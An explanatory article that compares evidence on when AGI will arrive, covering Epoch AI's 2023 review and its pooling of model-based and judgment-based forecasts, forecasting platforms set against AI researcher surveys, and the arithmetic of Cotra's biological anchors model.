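# Forecasting platforms, expert surveys and compute models as evidence on when AGI will arrive

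## The three kinds of source and Epoch's 2023 comparison

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of mental work. Forecasts of when it will arrive differ by decades, and the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) found "nothing close to an expert consensus". Anyone who wants a date therefore has to decide which sources to trust. The usual ones are forecasting platforms, surveys of AI researchers and models built around the cost of computation.

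A forecasting platform is a website that collects predictions from many people and combines them into one running forecast. On Metaculus, users enter probabilities, and the site scores those forecasts once the outcome is known. On Manifold, users trade with play money, and the market price serves as the probability. Anyone can check a platform's past accuracy, but most of that record concerns events much nearer in time than AGI.

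An expert survey is a questionnaire sent to people chosen for their knowledge of AI, and nobody scores their answers afterwards. The best-known series comes from AI Impacts, a group that researches trends in AI development. For the 2022 edition, the group contacted 4,271 researchers who had published at one of two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 738 replied.

A compute model estimates when advanced AI will arrive by projecting when enough computation to train it will be affordable. The leading example is the "biological anchors" report, which Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2020 at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It estimates the computation needed through comparisons with the human brain, a human lifetime, the genome and evolution.

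These sources forecast different events. Cotra's model forecasts transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that affects the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. AI Impacts asks about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Metaculus and many individual forecasters predict when AGI will arrive, each using their own definition. All the sources give a median date, the year by which a forecast gives a 50% chance that the event has happened. A forecast with a median of 2040 can still give substantial probability to dates as far apart as 2030 and 2100.

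Forecasters also differ in whether they take the inside view and reason from details of the case, such as falling chip prices and better algorithms, or take the outside view, setting those details aside to ask how often and how fast comparable things have happened before.

### The forecasts Epoch compared

In January 2023 Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies the trajectory of AI, compared ten forecasts. Wynroe, Atkinson and Sevilla (2023) put them into a common format in *Literature review of transformative artificial intelligence timelines*, and eight Epoch staff members rated how much they trusted each one.

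The review splits the ten into five model-based and five judgment-based forecasts. A model-based forecast comes from an explicit model, so a reader can change an assumption and see how the date changes. A judgment-based forecast is what a person or group believes after taking everything into account, without an explicit model. Epoch AI likened the models to forming a prior (the probability one holds before seeing the specific evidence) and the judgments to forming a posterior (the probability one holds afterwards). The idea is that a forecaster can read all the models and then correct for whatever they leave out.

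Biological anchors is the main inside-view model in the review. Its chief rival, Tom Davidson's outside-view model, gives much later dates. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) asked what probability of AGI by 2036 a person should assign if they had been isolated since AI research began in 1956. This person knows only how many researchers and how much computation the field used each year, and that AGI has not yet arrived. AGI here means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

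A natural starting point is Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of success on the next trial at 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* failures and no successes. After 64 years without AGI, the chance is 1 in 66 for the following year and about 20% over the sixteen years to 2036. But at *n* = 0 the rule gives AGI an even chance in the first year anyone worked on it, which Davidson considered implausibly high. The fix, in its simplest form, replaces the 2 with a larger number *X*, making the chance 1/(*X* + *n*). Davidson compared AGI with other ambitious technologies and favoured an *X* between 100 and 1,000. An *X* of 300 gives about 4% by 2036.

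That figure rises if a "trial" is a fixed percentage increase in research effort or computation instead of a calendar year, because both have grown so fast that the coming years contain many trials. Davidson combined these versions, assigned a 10% probability to AGI being impossible, and arrived at an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs that Davidson found plausible gave 5% to 35% by 2100.

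One reader of Epoch's explainer, *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, objected that the model's idea of a first trial made no sense for something as continuous as research. Davidson's defence is that the model can do without trials and start directly from a probability distribution over the total effort AGI will take. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, defended Laplace's original rule in the comments on Davidson's forum summary, *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)* (2021). Sempere calculated that if AGI has still not arrived by 2028, Laplace's rule gives about a 10% chance that it will by 2036, and argued that this was hardly absurd. Davidson replied that the repaired model would give about 4% on the same assumption, and that technology this transformative has rarely if ever come from so little effort. Davidson never offered the result as an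 all-things-considered view, since the model doesn't account for how good current AI systems are.

Epoch's staff gave little weight to the three remaining models. One extrapolates the rate of major AI insights since 1945. Another estimates the arrival date of whole brain emulation, which means running a scanned human brain on a computer. The "phase transitions" model uses the number of times the world economy doubled between past shifts to a new mode of production to estimate when the next shift will come.

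Epoch's comparison included five forecasts based on judgment. Four were the AI Impacts survey of 2022, the Metaculus forecast from 11 October 2022 (made by 314 forecasters), Cotra's personal view two years after the biological anchors report, and the view of Holden Karnofsky, who drew on several of the models above. The fifth, which Epoch's staff trusted most, came from Samotsvety, a team of forecasters picked for strong results on Metaculus and in forecasting contests.

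Samotsvety (2023) made its forecast at Epoch's request. Eight members gave probabilities for a system passing an adversarial Turing test, in which human judges try hard to identify the machine. The system passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least a third of the human participants, who come from the top 5% in general knowledge and may consult experts. The eight medians ranged from 2034 to 2060 and averaged 2041. An earlier round had given a 32% chance within twenty years. The members said their estimates had risen partly because they had spent time with the newest systems, and partly because they had moved from outside-view arguments such as Laplace's rule towards thinking through AI progress year by year.

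| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median | Staff weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Models** | | | | | |
| Biological anchors | 8% | 47% | 78% | 2052 | 0.50 |
| Semi-informative priors | 6% | 11% | 20% | after 2100 | 0.28 |
| Phase transitions | 3% | 8% | 21% | after 2100 | 0.16 |
| Insights | 4% | 8% | 15% | after 3000 | 0.03 |
| Whole brain emulation | 1% | 25% | 88% | 2064 | 0.03 |
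| *Models pooled* | 8% | 27% | 54% | 2089 | |
| **Judgments** | | | | | |
| Samotsvety | 28% | 60% | 89% | 2043 | 0.40 |
| Metaculus | 29% | 63% | 83% | 2039 | 0.23 |
| Cotra's own view | 15% | 60% | 97% | 2040 | 0.17 |
| Karnofsky | 24% | 44% | 67% | 2060 | 0.12 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2022 | 12% | 40% | 74% | 2059 | 0.08 |
| *Judgments pooled* | 25% | 57% | 88% | 2045 | |

The weights in the last column can be compared only within a group, because they sum to one separately for models and for judgments. The 0.50 for biological anchors is a share of the trust given to models, and the 0.23 for Metaculus is a share of the trust given to judgments, so these figures don't show that Epoch trusted biological anchors twice as much as Metaculus. The staff also used a different criterion for each group. They estimated how likely a model's assumptions were to be essentially right, and how likely a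 forecaster was to be well calibrated on this problem, meaning that things given a 60% chance come true about 60% of the time.

### How the review pools them

Epoch AI took a weighted average of the models' probabilities, treating the staff weight for each model as the chance that its assumptions hold. The justification is the law of total probability. The overall chance of TAI is the sum, across the models, of the chance that a model's assumptions hold times the chance of TAI if they do.

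Averaging the models this way makes sense only if at most one of them can be right. Daniel Eth, commenting on the forum copy of Sevilla's *Literature review of TAI timelines* (2023), pointed out that brain emulation is a separate route to TAI and doesn't compete with the other models. This is a good objection. If ordinary machine learning had a 47% chance of producing TAI by 2050 and emulation had an independent 25% chance, the chance of TAI by either route would be about 60%, yet averaging the two would give a figure below 47%. Sevilla replied that many of the other models, such as the outside-view ones, implicitly cover emulation already. Because emulation has a weight of only 0.03, the disagreement makes little difference to the result.

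The judgments need a different method because they are complete opinions on the same question from people with different information. Epoch combined them using the geometric mean of odds, which it regarded as best practice in forecasting. This method converts each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), takes the weighted average of the logarithms of the odds, and converts the result back into a probability. It gives confident forecasts more influence than plain averaging does. If one expert says 10% and another says 1%, the plain average is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds gives about 3.2%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* disputes this default and argues for the plain average.

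The pooled judgment for 2050 is easy to work out by hand:

| Forecast | Chance by 2050 | Odds | Log odds | Weight | Log odds × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety | 60% | 1.50 | 0.405 | 0.40 | 0.162 |
| Metaculus | 63% | 1.70 | 0.532 | 0.23 | 0.122 |
| Cotra's own view | 60% | 1.50 | 0.405 | 0.17 | 0.069 |
| Karnofsky | 44% | 0.79 | −0.241 | 0.12 | −0.029 |
| AI Impacts survey | 40% | 0.67 | −0.405 | 0.08 | −0.032 |

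The last column sums to 0.292. That corresponds to odds of 1.34, or a probability of 57%, the figure in Epoch's table.

If Epoch's staff had instead trusted AI researchers more than forecasters, and had given the survey a weight of 0.23 and Metaculus 0.08, the sum would have fallen to 0.151 and the pooled chance from 57% to 54%. As of early 2023, then, the choice of which group to trust more changed the pooled chance by only three percentage points. The choice of pooling method also matters little here, because the plain weighted average of the same five numbers is also 57%.

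The pooled result for the models depends more on the weights than the result for judgments does. Swapping the weights of biological anchors and semi-informative priors lowers a plain average of the table's figures for 2100 from 51% to 38%, which pushes the median past 2100. Epoch AI warned of this sensitivity and added that the pooled result for the models depends even more on the aggregation method than on the weights. The models' pooled median of 2089 is therefore less robust than the median of 2045 for judgments.

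The two medians are 44 years apart because nearly half the weight among the models (0.47) went to outside-view models, which leave a large chance that AI needs breakthroughs nobody can yet foresee and will take centuries. No judgment in the table has a median later than 2060. Epoch suspected that most of the forecasters were taking an inside view based on recent progress in machine learning. It could not tell whether they rejected the outside-view models or accepted the reasoning but used different inputs.

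Vasco Grilo, another commenter on Sevilla's post, asked how much weight each group should get. The review doesn't assign weights. Epoch describes the judgments as a posterior that already includes the models as its prior. The judgments should therefore get all the weight, but only if the forecasters took proper account of the models, in which case averaging 2089 with 2045 would count the models twice. The review contains no evidence that they did.

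### The staff's reasons

Epoch AI reported that its staff knew the work of Samotsvety and Metaculus and had relatively high trust in their forecasting ability. Opinions differed more about the AI Impacts survey, partly because it was the only opt-in survey in the group. Researchers who expect AGI soon may have been more likely to reply. The brain emulation model scored low because current AI has little to do with brain emulation and because the model's projections of computing power had not come true.

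Forecasters are trusted for their track records, but Samotsvety noted that its own record comes mostly from questions about geopolitics and technology that resolve within twelve months, and Epoch conceded that nobody knows how accurate Metaculus users are about AI in the long term. Forecasters who are good at short-range questions also disagree about long-range ones. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports on a 2022 tournament whose participants included superforecasters, people selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. The superforecasters gave about a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2030. Samotsvety's average for AGI by the same year, under its own definition, was 31%. The definitions differ, but surely not by enough to explain such a large gap. If Epoch had included the tournament instead of Samotsvety,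 it might have given the largest weight among the judgments to a far more sceptical forecast.

The eight staff members whose weights were averaged disagreed widely. Their weights ranged from 0.14 to 0.83 for biological anchors and from 0.05 to 0.47 for Cotra's personal view. No one gave the survey more than 0.18, and everyone gave Samotsvety at least 0.24. Pooling the table's 2050 figures using each person's weights in turn gives a range of 16% to 41% for the models and a narrower range of 54% to 59% for the judgments.

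This bears on the fair complaint that eight colleagues at one organisation are a poor panel to judge the forecasts. People elsewhere did see things differently. *Deference on AI timelines* (2023) surveyed 91 forum users in October 2022 about whose views on AI timelines they deferred to, and found that, apart from themselves, they named Cotra most often. A different panel would have reached nearly the same date from the judgments, but the complaint has force for the models. Epoch replied that the weights roughly reflect relative trust within the team, that nobody should read them as exact, and that the review was meant to describe the forecasts, not rule on them.

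### Definitions, fitted curves and borrowed opinions

The ten forecasts do not all answer the same question, although pooling treats them as if they did. Samotsvety's forecast, Yagudin, Mann and Sempere's *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines* (2023), used a Turing-test definition. A commenter on the forum version pointed out that a machine could transform the economy while judges could still tell it from a person, or could pass as a person but be too expensive to replace anyone. Yagudin answered that the team had told its forecasters to follow the spirit of the definition and ignore such edge cases. That probably helped, but it also made it less clear what the eight forecasters were predicting. Epoch AI acknowledged the general problem and advised taking the pooled dates with "an extra pinch of salt".

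Some of the numbers in the table are Epoch's rather than the forecasters'. Few sources gave a probability for every year, so Epoch fitted a gamma distribution, a smooth curve, to the points it had. Karnofsky had given a probability of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. Epoch fitted the last two points, and the resulting curve reaches 10% in 2024 and 24% in 2030, much earlier than Karnofsky's estimates suggest. A gamma curve also eventually approaches 100%, so it can't represent the view that AGI may never arrive. Two Samotsvety members declined to name a year for 90% because they thought a catastrophe might prevent AGI from ever arriving. This may be why the team's average of 81% by 2100 became 89% in Epoch's version. The fit seems to have distorted only the tails, as the median moved only from 2041 to 2043. Epoch warned readers that the fitted curves would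 misrepresent some of what the forecasters believed.

A more serious problem is that the sources influence one another. Agreement among ten forecasts is strong evidence if they were made independently, but it might count for no more than a single forecast if all the forecasters had read the same report. In a comment on Sevilla's post, a reader called Lizka wished it were easier to see how independent the approaches were, and assumed that the Metaculus number already took the others into account.

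Many of the judgment-based forecasts borrow from the models or from each other. Cotra's personal forecast comes from the biological anchors model with revised inputs, so one framework supplies the top-weighted model and a sixth of the judgment pool. Karnofsky relied on several of the models. *Deference on AI timelines* put Cotra, Karnofsky and biological anchors in a single cluster because their views depend on similar assumptions or arguments. Some of Samotsvety's forecasters gave substantial weight to semi-informative priors. One of the eight Samotsvety members submitted 44% by 2050, 67% by 2100 and a median of 2060, which are Karnofsky's three figures in Epoch's table. The 44% hints at borrowing, because Epoch interpolated that figure from the dates Karnofsky gave, but the match may be a coincidence. If it is not, Karnofsky's opinion entered the pool twice, once at a weight of 0.12 and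 again inside Samotsvety's 0.40.

Neither pooling method corrects for any of this. The judgments fall in a narrow range, which made the pooled date look robust to the choice of weights, but they may agree partly because the forecasters read and talked to one another. One reader of the review concluded that an echo chamber had formed and that outside-view models such as Davidson's deserved much more weight because they were independent of it. This concern is a fair reason to treat the agreement around 2040 to 2060 as weaker evidence than five separate forecasts would normally provide. It is not a reason to trust Davidson's dates because they are different, since an independent model can still be wrong. Epoch's caveats cover the definitions and the curves, but their only mention of the borrowing is that judgments may take models as inputs.

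Epoch revised the review soon after publication to include Samotsvety's new forecast. It said it hoped to revisit the review again, but does not seem to have done so. The Metaculus figures still date from October 2022, and Epoch AI's page of work on timelines, *The future of AI*, lists reports up to July 2026 but no new edition of the review. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours has since published its own comparison, *Shrinking AGI timelines*, which covers five groups of forecasters, all of which had brought their dates forward in recent years.

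## Forecasting platforms against surveys of AI researchers

In October 2026 the median forecast on Metaculus for the first general AI system was November 2030. The date people usually quote from AI researchers is 2047, which comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024). Much of the 17-year gap probably exists because the two groups answered different questions at different times, rather than because skilled forecasters disagree with AI experts.

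The case for Metaculus is that its users get practice and feedback. The platform scores their forecasts, so they find out when they have forecast badly, and they can revise a forecast the day news breaks. Many have spent years turning vague expectations into probabilities, which AI researchers seldom have to do. About 1,900 people have forecast the general question, all using the same resolution criteria, the written conditions for when a question counts as answered.

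AI researchers know first-hand which problems in their field have been solved and which have not. Their survey also starts from a known population, so outsiders can check who replied, whereas nobody can say what population the 1,900 forecasters represent. Katja Grace, who has led all four editions of the survey since 2016, described the 2023 edition in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The team wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone it could reach who had published at one of six leading AI venues. The invitation gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and the team offered payment and sent many reminders so that people with no special interest in the subject would reply too. About 15% of those invited replied, which is ordinary for a mailing of that size; a similar survey in 2025 got 4%. Beforehand, the team had asked test respondents to talk through their answers aloud, to find questions that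 people misread. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end.

### What the questions ask

In the weak version of the platform's question, a single "weakly general" AI system must do four things: pass the kind of Turing test used to award the silver prize in the Loebner chatbot contest, score at least 90% on puzzles that take common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, reach the 75th percentile of students on the SAT maths exam, and explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

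The general version is harder. Its Turing test lasts two hours, and the judges, who can send images and audio, try to expose the machine. The system must average 90% on a large set of exam questions, with at least 75% in every subject, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt. It must also be able to control a robot that assembles a complicated model car from written instructions.

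Manifold's market *AGI When?* resolves to the year when an AI system exists that could pass a "high quality, adversarial Turing test". The criteria are still a draft and cite similar tests, including a public bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. In that bet, judges interview people and machines by text, and the machine wins if the judges can't reliably pick it out.

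HLMI, the survey's main target, covers every task that human workers do. The second target, full automation of labour, covers every occupation, and is met when machines could be built to do any job better and more cheaply than human workers. For both targets, respondents are meant to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore work that is meant to be done by a human, such as jury service. Both targets are much harder to meet than the platforms' criteria. A system could meet every condition of the general question and still be unable to nurse a patient or run a building site. The platform's forecast should therefore be earlier than the survey's, even if forecasters and researchers held the same beliefs about AI.

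| Question | Earlier point | Median | Later point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI (October 2026) | 25% by September 2026 | September 2027 | 75% by November 2029 |
| Metaculus, general AI (October 2026) | 25% by March 2028 | November 2030 | 75% by October 2036 |
| Grace and colleagues, HLMI (2023) | 20% by 2031 | 2047 | 80% by 2110 |
| Grace and colleagues, full automation (2023) | 20% by 2051 | 2116 | 80% by 2843 |

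Forecasts from both platforms and surveys have moved earlier since 2022. In the surveys, the median for HLMI fell from about 2060 to 2047 in one year, and the median for full automation fell from 2164 to 2116. The platform forecast that Epoch used in October 2022 had a median of 2039, and by early 2025 the median on the general question was about the middle of 2030. AI improved quickly over the next year and a half or so, yet that median ended a few months later than it began. The middle half of the forecast did narrow, from about twelve years to eight and a half. The most likely explanation for the lack of movement in the median is that the question requires a system to assemble a model car, and robots have lagged behind systems that only handle text and code.

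### Wording and arithmetic in the survey

The survey doubles as an experiment on its own wording, because AI Impacts assigns people to different versions of a question at random. Half the respondents named the year by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of happening (the fixed-probabilities version). The other half gave the chance that it would happen within a set number of years (the fixed-years version). Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, published the raw answers, and the medians were as follows:

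| Target | Fixed probabilities | Fixed years |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20, 90% in 50 | 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20, 50% within 40 |
| Full automation | 10% in 40 years, 50% in 70, 90% in 100 | 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20, 10% within 50 |

Respondents asked for a year typically gave 2043 as the date by which HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving, while the answers of those asked for probabilities implied 2063. That difference is larger than the gap between the platform and the survey's headline forecast. The two groups also differed on single jobs. Half of those asked for probabilities gave retail sales work a 90% chance or less of being automatable by 2073, but at least 85% of those asked for years thought the chance would reach 90% before then.

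The gap between HLMI and full automation is far larger, at 69 years, and harder to justify. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation, or very nearly. Combining tasks into a job is itself something workers do, so even if a job is more than a list of tasks, as some people argue, it is hard to see what could be left over that would take until 2116. However, only the HLMI questions included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, and the full-automation question came after a series about particular occupations. Thinking about surgeons and truck drivers one at a time may bring to mind obstacles that the phrase "every task" does not.

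Works that cite the 2023 survey rarely report its later date, the one for full automation. Adamczewski looked at 20 of them and found that six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both dates and 13 gave neither. To address this, Adamczewski pooled the two questions with equal weight, which yields a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The researchers' date is therefore 13, 17, 43 or 86 years later than the platform's, depending on whether one uses 2043, 2047, 2073 or 2116. A single pooled date at least stops people from choosing the one they like. But a median that can shift by decades with the wording is weak evidence that researchers hold any settled view about the date, and Adamczewski conceded that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable".

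The combined survey forecast depends little on how curves are fitted to the answers. Each respondent supplies three points, and AI Impacts fits a gamma curve to them, the same family that Epoch used. A gamma curve can match two points exactly but usually not three. In one bad case, a respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years and the fitted curve implied 99.98%. Adamczewski refitted the answers with curves that pass through all three points, and the combined forecast hardly changed.

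Combining the curves is harder. AI Impacts averages respondents' probabilities for each year, whereas Adamczewski used the median probability, with very low confidence that this was an improvement. Using the median lowers the probability that the event will have happened by early dates and raises it for late dates, but leaves the median year about the same. Epoch's preferred method, the geometric mean of odds, fails here because many people answer 0% or 100%, and a single such answer can pull the whole result to that extreme. For full automation by 2080 or 2100, answers cluster near 0% and near 100%, so an average between them represents almost nobody's view.

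### Who answers, and when

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, raises the same concern as Epoch about who replies to the survey, and warns of too many optimists among the respondents. Some researchers also refuse to take part on principle. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined, objecting in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many were written from the perspective of people who fear extinction.

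In the AI Impacts survey, respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median probability of human extinction or something comparably bad as everyone else. This is good evidence that worried people don't drive that result, but it does little to show whether people who expect AI soon were more likely to reply. On dates, the demographic evidence suggests the opposite bias. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia replied at 84% of the average rate and expected HLMI earlier than the rest, so a representative sample would probably give a slightly earlier year. Forecasting platforms also face selection bias, since people presumably forecast AGI because AI already interests them, and the platforms can't measure it.

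The survey's answers also go out of date. AI Impacts questioned 1,580 researchers for its next edition in December 2024 but did not post the results until September 2026, when the answers were 21 months old. The headline of its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the change as "sooner than we thought". Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, points out that one answer was especially out of date. The median researcher did not expect AI to solve an unsolved problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054, but by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

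Forecasters who publish whenever they like can respond to new evidence within days. In November 2026 the AI evaluation organisation METR estimated that AI progress at the company Anthropic was about twice its historical rate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, promptly moved their forecast for a superhuman AI researcher into 2027. The most bullish of them had previously given it an even chance before 2029. That milestone is narrower than AGI on any of the definitions above, but the speed of the revision suggests how much a survey can miss. The HLMI median fell by 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 editions. Another shift of that size would bring it to 2034 and remove most of the gap with the platform.

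### Weak points of the platforms

Scoring encourages accuracy much less on a question about AGI than on one about next month's election, because a forecaster gets no score until the question resolves, which may take years. A trader on Manifold can profit sooner by selling when the price moves, as one commenter on the market suggested. This rewards traders for predicting what other traders will think next year, which may have little to do with when AGI will arrive.

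Precise criteria also cause problems, because a forecast for the weak question is partly a forecast of whether anyone will train a general system on an Atari game from 1984, run all the tests and announce the result. In October 2026, a quarter of the probability on that question was still on dates before 23 September 2026. Either some users had not updated their forecasts, or they believed that an existing system would meet the criteria but nobody had checked.

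The platform's dates are also hard to reconcile. A third Metaculus question asks how long after weak AGI the first superintelligent AI will appear, and the median is 28 months. Adding that to the weak AGI median of September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the median for the first *general* AI. Medians don't strictly add up, and only 357 people had answered the third question. Even so, superintelligence arriving before general intelligence makes sense only if "general" refers to something like a robot's ability to build a model car. Question wording can evidently distort a platform's date much as it distorts a survey's.

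Vague criteria are no better, as traders on the Manifold page disagreed about whether anyone had planned a suitable test. One thought the organisers of the Kurzweil-Kapor bet were committed to holding a test in 2029, but doubted anyone would ever train a model to lie well enough to pass it. In a 2025 experiment, people picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time after five-minute conversations. Traders disagreed about how much this counted towards the much longer test they had in mind.

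The market's headline year is a mean, not a median, and the answer "2049" also covers every later date. In 2025 one trader noticed that the headline year was 2031 even though the probabilities for individual years up to 2029 added up to 62%, which puts the median in 2029 or earlier. By May 2026 the headline year was 2046. If that figure reflected traders' views, they would have cut the chance of a pass by 2029 to about a fifth at most, during a year of rapid progress in AI. A display fault or a few large bets could produce such a figure as easily as a change of opinion, so it is safer not to use it as Manifold's date for AGI.

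### Experts and superforecasters on one question

The fairest way to compare forecasting skill with knowledge of AI is to ask forecasters and AI experts the same question at the same time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) comes close to this. The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, and in April and May 2026 it asked about AGI. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

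The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. If it does arrive by then, the experts' median year is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. These dates are earlier than unconditional medians would be because they exclude the possibility that AGI comes later or never. As a rough correction, an overall chance of 50% corresponds to 62.5% (0.5/0.8) on the conditional forecast. The experts' conditional forecast reaches 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, so linear interpolation puts their unconditional median in 2057 or 2058. The superforecasters' would be about 2055 if their forecasts are spread out in the same way.

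Panelists were forecasting whether and when more than half the panel would agree that AGI exists, not when it would arrive. A panelist who expects AGI in 2045 but thinks colleagues will argue about it for another five years should answer 2050. Relying on the panel's judgment lets the institute settle questions that have no objective test, but it has caused confusion before. In the panel's first survey, in 2025, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what share of panelists would later choose each description as the best match. It presented the average answer for rapid progress, 23%, as a 23% chance. Critics replied that a predicted vote share isn't a probability, since a candidate whom everyone expects to get 55% of the vote has a much better than 55% chance of winning. The institute corrected its report. It avoided this mistake in the AGI question by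 asking for the probability of a majority, though the answers still depend on how the panel will use the word "AGI".

Critics had also complained that even the "slow" description assumed a lot of progress and so might make fast progress seem normal. One author of the report replied that the wording "best matching" allowed for slower outcomes too. The AGI question doesn't require a choice between scenarios, so it is better for comparing the groups.

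Experts and superforecasters were only three years apart on that question. They were also close on a nearer milestone, AI completing eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability, which experts expected by 2030, superforecasters by 2028 and the public by 2037. Forecasting skill is therefore unlikely to explain the gap between Metaculus and the researchers. LEAP's superforecasters have that skill, and their date is 17 years later than the platform's even before the correction for AGI never arriving. The rest of the difference must come from LEAP's more demanding definition or from the kind of person who chooses to forecast AGI on a public website, and the panel's data aren't enough to separate the two.

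LEAP also gives some reason to doubt that researchers' dates are late mainly because the surveys are old. Its experts answered in 2026 and could ignore physical work, yet their corrected date of about 2058 is later than the 2047 that researchers gave for HLMI in 2023. LEAP's definition refers to "every" occupation, and the question about occupations produced the very late dates in the AI Impacts survey.

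## The biological anchors model against human judgement

Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report sets out each step behind its forecast, whereas surveys and platforms give only a date. Epoch's staff assigned the report half of the weight they gave to models. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a 2021 episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP, Cotra defined transformative AI (TAI) as software that speeds up economic growth tenfold, so that the world economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25.

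### From brains to a date

The first half of the model estimates how much computation it would take to train such software with the algorithms of 2020. The unit is the floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic. GPT-3, the most advanced AI of that year, took about 10²³ of them. Nobody knew what TAI would take, so Cotra made six guesses from biology and weighted them:

| Anchor | What it takes from biology | Weight |
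|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation a brain performs between birth and adulthood | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network about as powerful as a brain, learning from tasks of seconds to minutes | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same network, learning from tasks of up to several days | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same network, learning from tasks of weeks to years | 15% |
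| Genome | A network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | The computation of all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10% |

The remaining 10% allows for all six guesses being too low. Each guess is a wide distribution, and together they range from about 10²⁴ to about 10⁵² operations.

The "horizon" in the table is the effective horizon, the time a system must work before its performance can be judged. This is about a second for a system that predicts the next word of a text, but may be months for one that runs a research project. The number of operations needed for training is the network's operations per second, times the horizon in seconds, times the number of examples it needs. In Cotra's middle case, the network performs 10¹⁶ operations a second and needs about 22 trillion examples. Training it takes about 7 × 10³⁰ operations with a horizon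 of 32 seconds, and a thousand times more with a horizon of nine hours.

The second half of the model estimates how much computation developers can afford, using three trends. By default, spending on the largest training run reaches $1 billion in 2025 and then doubles every two years, up to a ceiling of 1% of US economic output. A dollar buys 10¹⁷ operations in 2020, and that number doubles every two and a half years. Better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years.

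The chance of TAI by year *Y* is then the chance that a developer could afford the required computation that year: *P*(TAI by *Y*) = *P*(*C* ≤ *A*(*Y*)), where *C* is the computation required with 2020 algorithms and *A*(*Y*) is the computation a developer could afford in year *Y*, measured in the same units.

By 2036, spending has doubled five and a half times since 2025, to $45 billion. After 16 years of falling prices, a dollar buys 8.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, 84 times as many as in 2020, so $45 billion buys 3.8 × 10²⁹. If algorithms have also become 84 times as efficient, this is equivalent to 3.2 × 10³¹ operations with the algorithms of 2020. About 17% of Cotra's distribution lies at or below that amount.

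| Year | Largest training run | Operations per dollar | Gain from algorithms | Affordable, in 2020 terms | Chance of TAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | $5.7 billion | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | 16-fold | 1.4 × 10²⁹ | 8% |
| 2036 | $45 billion | 8.4 × 10¹⁸ | 84-fold | 3.2 × 10³¹ | 17% |
| 2050 | $510 billion | 4.1 × 10²⁰ | 4,100-fold | 8.6 × 10³⁵ | 47% |

These sums are approximate, because they use one rate of algorithmic progress where Cotra used slightly different rates for different anchors. The last column is the full model's output, which Epoch AI lists with a median of 2052. Cotra thought the rule would overstate the chance of TAI over the first few years, since assembling data and testing a system take time even when the computation is cheap. Cotra also thought it would understate the chance fifty years out, because researchers might have found an entirely different route by then.

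### The case for the model and its critics

Cotra published conservative and aggressive alternatives to the default inputs. According to *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, the conservative inputs give a median of 2090 and the aggressive ones 2040, and the chance of TAI by 2036 ranges from 2% to 45%. That range is very wide, but readers can trace it to particular assumptions and update them as data come in, which they can't do when a researcher only answers "2047" on a questionnaire.

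Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, argued in 2021 that the whole method was mistaken. He said that engineers don't build intelligence the way evolution did, so the computation that brains use has little bearing on what AI will need. He also expected some new approach to make the calculations irrelevant. Even someone who accepted them, he thought, should expect AGI before 2050, because if current methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first.

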